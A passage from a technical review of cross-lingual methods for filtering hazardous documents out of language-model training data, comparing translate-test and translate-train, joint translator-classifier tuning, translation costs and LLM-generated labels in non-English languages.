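| MARC (star ratings of reviews) | 60.6% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
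| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 69.1% | 67.6% | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| XStoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 84.6% | 86.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| EXAMS (school exam questions) | 36.0% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 46.0% |
| Average | 69.6% | 70.9% | 72.9% | 76.2% |

Translate-test was best on four tasks and translate-train on two. The RoBERTa results are the fairer comparison, because much of DeBERTa's lead comes from being a better model. Translate-test scored 2 points higher on average than a multilingual encoder of the same generation.

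The test sets may overstate how well translate-test works. XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze consist of English items that people translated into other languages, and Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that translated text may be easier to translate back than original text. MARC's reviews and the EXAMS questions were not produced this way. RoBERTa with translate-test scored 1.5 points lower on MARC and 0.4 points higher on EXAMS than XLM-RoBERTa without translation. Web pages are more like MARC's reviews than like the translated items.

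### Why the best method depends on the task

To explain the differences, Artetxe and colleagues split the loss in a new language into five parts and worked out which methods each part affects.

| Source of loss | No translation | Translate-train | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation loses information from the document | No | No | Yes |
| Translated text differs in style from original text | No | Yes | Yes |
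| The multilingual encoder is weaker in English than an English-only one | Yes | Yes | No |
| The multilingual encoder is weaker in the new language than in English | Yes | Yes | No |
| The encoder represents the two languages differently, so a rule learned in one fits the other badly | Yes | No | No |

They used English data and translations of it to estimate how much of the drop in performance comes from lost information and how much from a difference in style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores 90% when it trains and tests on original English, 86% when it trains and tests on round-trip English (translated into another language and back), and 80% when it trains on original English and tests on round-trip English. The drop from 90% to 86% comes from lost information, since the training and test styles match in both cases. The drop from 86% to 80% comes from the difference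 in style. A round trip involves two translations, so the team halved each drop, which here gives 2 points for lost information and 3 for style. This assumes that translating into a language does as much damage as translating out of it.

They did this for 15 languages, five of them low-resource: Malagasy, Oromo, Javanese, Uyghur and Odia. The encoder was much weaker in the low-resource languages. On most tasks, the poor fit between languages mattered much less.

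This weakens the case for translate-train in the languages that need it most. Training on Odia examples can correct the poor fit, but the encoder still represents Odia poorly. Datta and colleagues found more encouraging results for hallucination detectors, where training on Urdu labels recovered most of the lost performance. They trained a small network on fixed activations, while Artetxe and colleagues retrained the whole encoder, and that retraining may already reduce the poor fit.

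Tasks that need knowledge or common sense, like choosing a story's ending, depended heavily on the encoder's quality, so they gained most from an English model. Rating reviews hardly depended on encoder quality, and translation errors outweighed the benefit of using an English model. Translation did the most damage on science questions, because they contain specialised terms and their short answer options give the translator little context.

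Hazard classification combines these cases. Recognising that a page is about virology is more like rating reviews, but judging whether the page is dangerous takes scientific knowledge, which favours a strong English model. Hazardous documents also use the kind of vocabulary that translators handle worst. The results on the six tasks therefore don't show which method would work better here, and nobody seems to have published a comparison on weapons documents.

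### Tuning the translator and the classifier together

A translator normally outputs one word at each position, even when another was almost as likely. The French *souche*, for example, can mean a strain of virus or a tree stump. If the translator gives "stump" a probability of 55% and "strain" 45%, it outputs "stump", and the classifier gets no sign that the text may be about viruses.

Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023), in *T3L*, passed the probabilities on instead. Their classifier receives an average of the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the translator considers each one:

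input at position *j* = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*v*) · *e*(*v*)

Here *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*v*) is the probability of word *v* at that position and *e*(*v*) is the classifier's vector for the word. Because the formula is smooth, classification errors can be used to adjust the translator too, so the two models can train together on a few labelled examples in the new language. However, both must use the same vocabulary, which rules out most existing English classifiers.

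The team built both parts from mBART, a multilingual model, and compared the result with an mBART classifier that received the original text. The scores measure accuracy, except for the legal documents, where they measure the average precision among each document's top-ranked labels.

| Test | Classifier alone, no new labels | T3L, no new labels | Classifier alone, 100 new labels | T3L, 100 new labels |
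|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 14 languages | 63.0 | 67.4 | 63.5 | 68.6 |
| News topics, 7 languages | 66.8 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Legal documents, 6 languages | 66.3 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 76.5 |

With 100 labelled examples per language, most of T3L's advantage disappeared on the news and legal documents. The baseline was also weak, given that XLM-RoBERTa averages about 80% on XNLI in the same 14 languages without any new labels.

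The results for Greek and Swahili are more useful to a filter's developer. The translator had not been trained on either language, and T3L scored 33.6% on XNLI in Greek, about chance, and 41.2% in Swahili. Training the translator on sentence pairs from TED talks, 30,582 in Greek and 7,633 in Swahili, raised T3L's accuracy to 70.0% and 59.7%. The ordinary classifier reached 57.1% and 50.3% with the same extra data. A few thousand translated sentences can make a poor translator usable, although XLM-RoBERTa still did better in both languages without translation.

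Modest translation quality may be enough in some languages. In one study, the classifier's accuracy stopped rising once the Spanish translator reached a BLEU score of about 22 out of 100 (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation). In Greek, accuracy was still rising at the best translation quality achieved.

Translating first also takes time. T3L was 8 times slower than the ordinary classifier on XNLI and 12 times slower on news articles, but only 11% slower on the legal documents.

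### What it costs to translate a corpus

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec and colleagues used about 750 GPU-hours to translate 5 million pages into English, or about 150 GPU-hours per million. The table applies that rate to jobs a hazard filter might need, so only its first row is a measurement.

| Job | Documents to translate | GPU-hours |
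|---|---|---|
| Sample for training the quality classifier | 5 million | 750 |
| The 198,184 training examples of O'Brien and colleagues, into 20 languages and back | 7.9 million | 1,200 |
| The same examples, into 100 languages | 19.8 million | 3,000 |
| One billion web pages, into English | 1 billion | 150,000 |
| All web text in the quality project's 100 languages | 5 billion | 750,000 |

The second and third rows are probably too low, since many of those examples are scientific papers and longer than a web page. The last row is calculated from a sample of 0.1% of the text in each language. It is about 23 times the 33,000 GPU-hours that Sabolčec and colleagues used to train all their language models, so they translated only a sample and trained a classifier that takes little compute to predict the English scores from the untranslated pages.

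A large project can still translate a whole corpus. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. They used small conventional translation models for all 36 languages and also used language models specialised in translation for 16 of them, which took about 3.1 million GPU-hours.

Their figures imply roughly 950 GPU-hours per million documents for the language models and 30 to 40 for the small ones. The GPUs and document lengths differ from those in the quality project, so these comparisons are rough. In a test in seven languages, native speakers rated the small models' translations about as highly, on average, as those of general-purpose language models. One of these was Qwen3-32B, which translated the pages for the quality classifier, though in the opposite direction.

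MultiSynt/MT translates out of English, as translate-train does. For translate-test, a developer may be able to start from existing translations. Idahl and colleagues cite FineTranslations, a 2026 dataset of web pages that a language model translated into English from more than 500 languages. An English hazard classifier could score those translations directly, and a developer who later changed the definition of a hazard could rescore them without translating the pages again.

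Another way to reduce translation is to translate only the suspicious pages. A multilingual classifier with a low threshold would select them, and an English classifier would classify the translations. Balani and Panda's English probe had an AUROC of 0.991 in Swahili when the harmless prompts were plainly harmless. If scores are normally distributed and web pages behave like those prompts, a threshold that catches 95% of hazardous pages would also pass on about 4.5% of the harmless ones. The English classifier would then handle the hard negatives in English, where the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.997.

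Translating 4.5% of a billion pages would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for translating all of them. In Amharic, where the AUROC was 0.977, the first stage would have to pass on about 12% of pages. The recall of the whole filter is again the product of the two stages' recalls, so 95% at the first stage and 90% at the second would give about 86%.

### Labels from a language model without translation

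A language model that understands Arabic can also label Arabic text directly. Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models* by asking Llama 3.1 70B to score English, Arabic and Romanian sentences from 0 to 5 for medical content. Meta, its developer, does not list Arabic or Romanian among the languages the model supports.

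Medical sentences, like hazardous ones, are rare in general text. So for Arabic, the team searched the English side of a translated corpus for 30 medical keywords, then drew 100,000 sentences with a keyword and 100,000 without. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on Llama's scores and measured how well it reproduced them on new sentences. The table gives the F1 for identifying sentences that scored 3 or more, and for identifying those that scored 5.

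| Sentences | Score of 3 or more | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| English, from the Arabic corpus | 0.917 | 0.734 |
| Arabic | 0.947 | 0.670 |
| English, from the Romanian corpus | 0.964 | 0.826 |
| Romanian | 0.976 | 0.779 |

The small classifier separated medical sentences from others as well in Arabic and Romanian as in English, but in those two languages it was worse at identifying the highest-scoring ones. A hazard filter has to make a similarly fine distinction between ordinary and dangerous biology.

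These figures measure only how well the small classifier agrees with Llama. If Llama mislabels Arabic sentences, the classifier learns the mistakes and the F1 stays high. As a test that didn't depend on agreement with Llama, the team trained translation systems on the text that each filter selected. On medical texts, systems trained on text chosen by filtering the Arabic or Romanian side did about as well as those trained on text chosen by filtering the English side, and usually better than those trained on a random selection.

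The classifier did not always give a sentence and its translation the same label. In the Arabic corpus, it marked 7.1% of sentences as medical when scoring the Arabic side and 4.5% when scoring the English side. For Romanian, the shares were 10.5% and 8.3%. This looks like a threshold shift in the opposite direction from the one Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages, so a developer can't assume that scores are always lower in languages other than English.

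The Arabic system trained on text selected with the 30 keywords also did surprisingly well, matching the best of the others when it had a million sentences of training text. But the keywords worked only because every Arabic sentence in that corpus had an English counterpart to search. To use them on ordinary Arabic web pages, a developer would first have to translate the pages or the keywords.

*Judging Quality Across Languages*, which also relied on labels from language models, says its method can be extended to any filtering criterion. For weapons documents, experts who read the language would still have to check the labels.

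### Where translation could fail for hazards

The obvious risk is that specialised terms will be mistranslated, and losing a few of them may matter more in a hazard filter than in a test of story endings. The French word *souche*, for example, can mean "strain" or "stump". A page that uses it twenty times will probably still look like virology if a few become "stump", but a short forum post may not. A translator that sees the whole document has more context for choosing the right word than one that works sentence by sentence.

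Machine translation can drop parts of long documents. When Artetxe and colleagues gave their untuned translation models a whole example at once, the output often contained only the first sentence. If a hazard filter lost the hazardous paragraph this way, the English classifier would give the page a low score with no sign of an error. Comparing the lengths of the original and the translation would catch the worst cases.

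A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests might also refuse to translate hazardous pages. A developer should count the refusals and send those pages for review, because a refusal suggests that the page may be hazardous.

Translated text also differs from native writing, sometimes in ways a simple program can detect. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a basic classifier trained on European Parliament texts to recognise translations was right 96.7% of the time in German and 88.5% in Spanish. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report in *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?* that translating English text into low-resource languages adds knowledge but somewhat reduces fluency.

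Translate-train can fail when only the hazardous examples are translated. Suppose a developer translates hazardous English papers into Swahili and uses ordinary Swahili web pages as the harmless examples. The classifier could then learn to recognise translated Swahili instead of hazards. It would do very well on a test built the same way but miss hazardous documents that Swahili speakers wrote. Using harmless English documents translated with the same program removes this clue, and adding some native harmless pages keeps the classifier from treating all native writing as unfamiliar.

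Translators are weakest in many of the languages where multilingual encoders are weakest, so switching methods may replace one source of error with another. The specialised language models in MultiSynt/MT covered only 16 languages, all European. Artetxe and colleagues dropped Quechua from one test because NLLB did not support it. Whether translate-test still helps in a language where both the translator and the encoder are weak depends on which is worse.

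Scoring Balani and Panda's back-translations of their hard Amharic prompts with the same probe would give a rough estimate of how much of the lost separation translate-test recovers. The round trip adds a second set of translation errors, but the prompts were originally in English, which makes them easier to translate than native Amharic text.

Translation cannot help with a hazard that the English labels never covered. If Russian scientists first described a dangerous method and English papers rarely mention it, translate-train gives the classifier the same labeled subjects in more languages, and translate-test gives it an accurate English account of a subject it never learned to flag. Artetxe and colleagues note that tasks can cover different topics in different languages, but they had no data to measure the effect.

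The closest evidence comes from MultiSynt/MT. Language models trained on translated English did worse than models trained on native Norwegian text at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, because the English source text lacked the idioms and local knowledge these tasks required.

For hazards, a developer would have to look for new subjects in the other language's literature. A large model given written rules, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, could help by screening a sample of Russian biology papers against a general description of what is dangerous instead of a list of known examples. Experts would then need to check the flagged papers and add the confirmed ones to the training labels.
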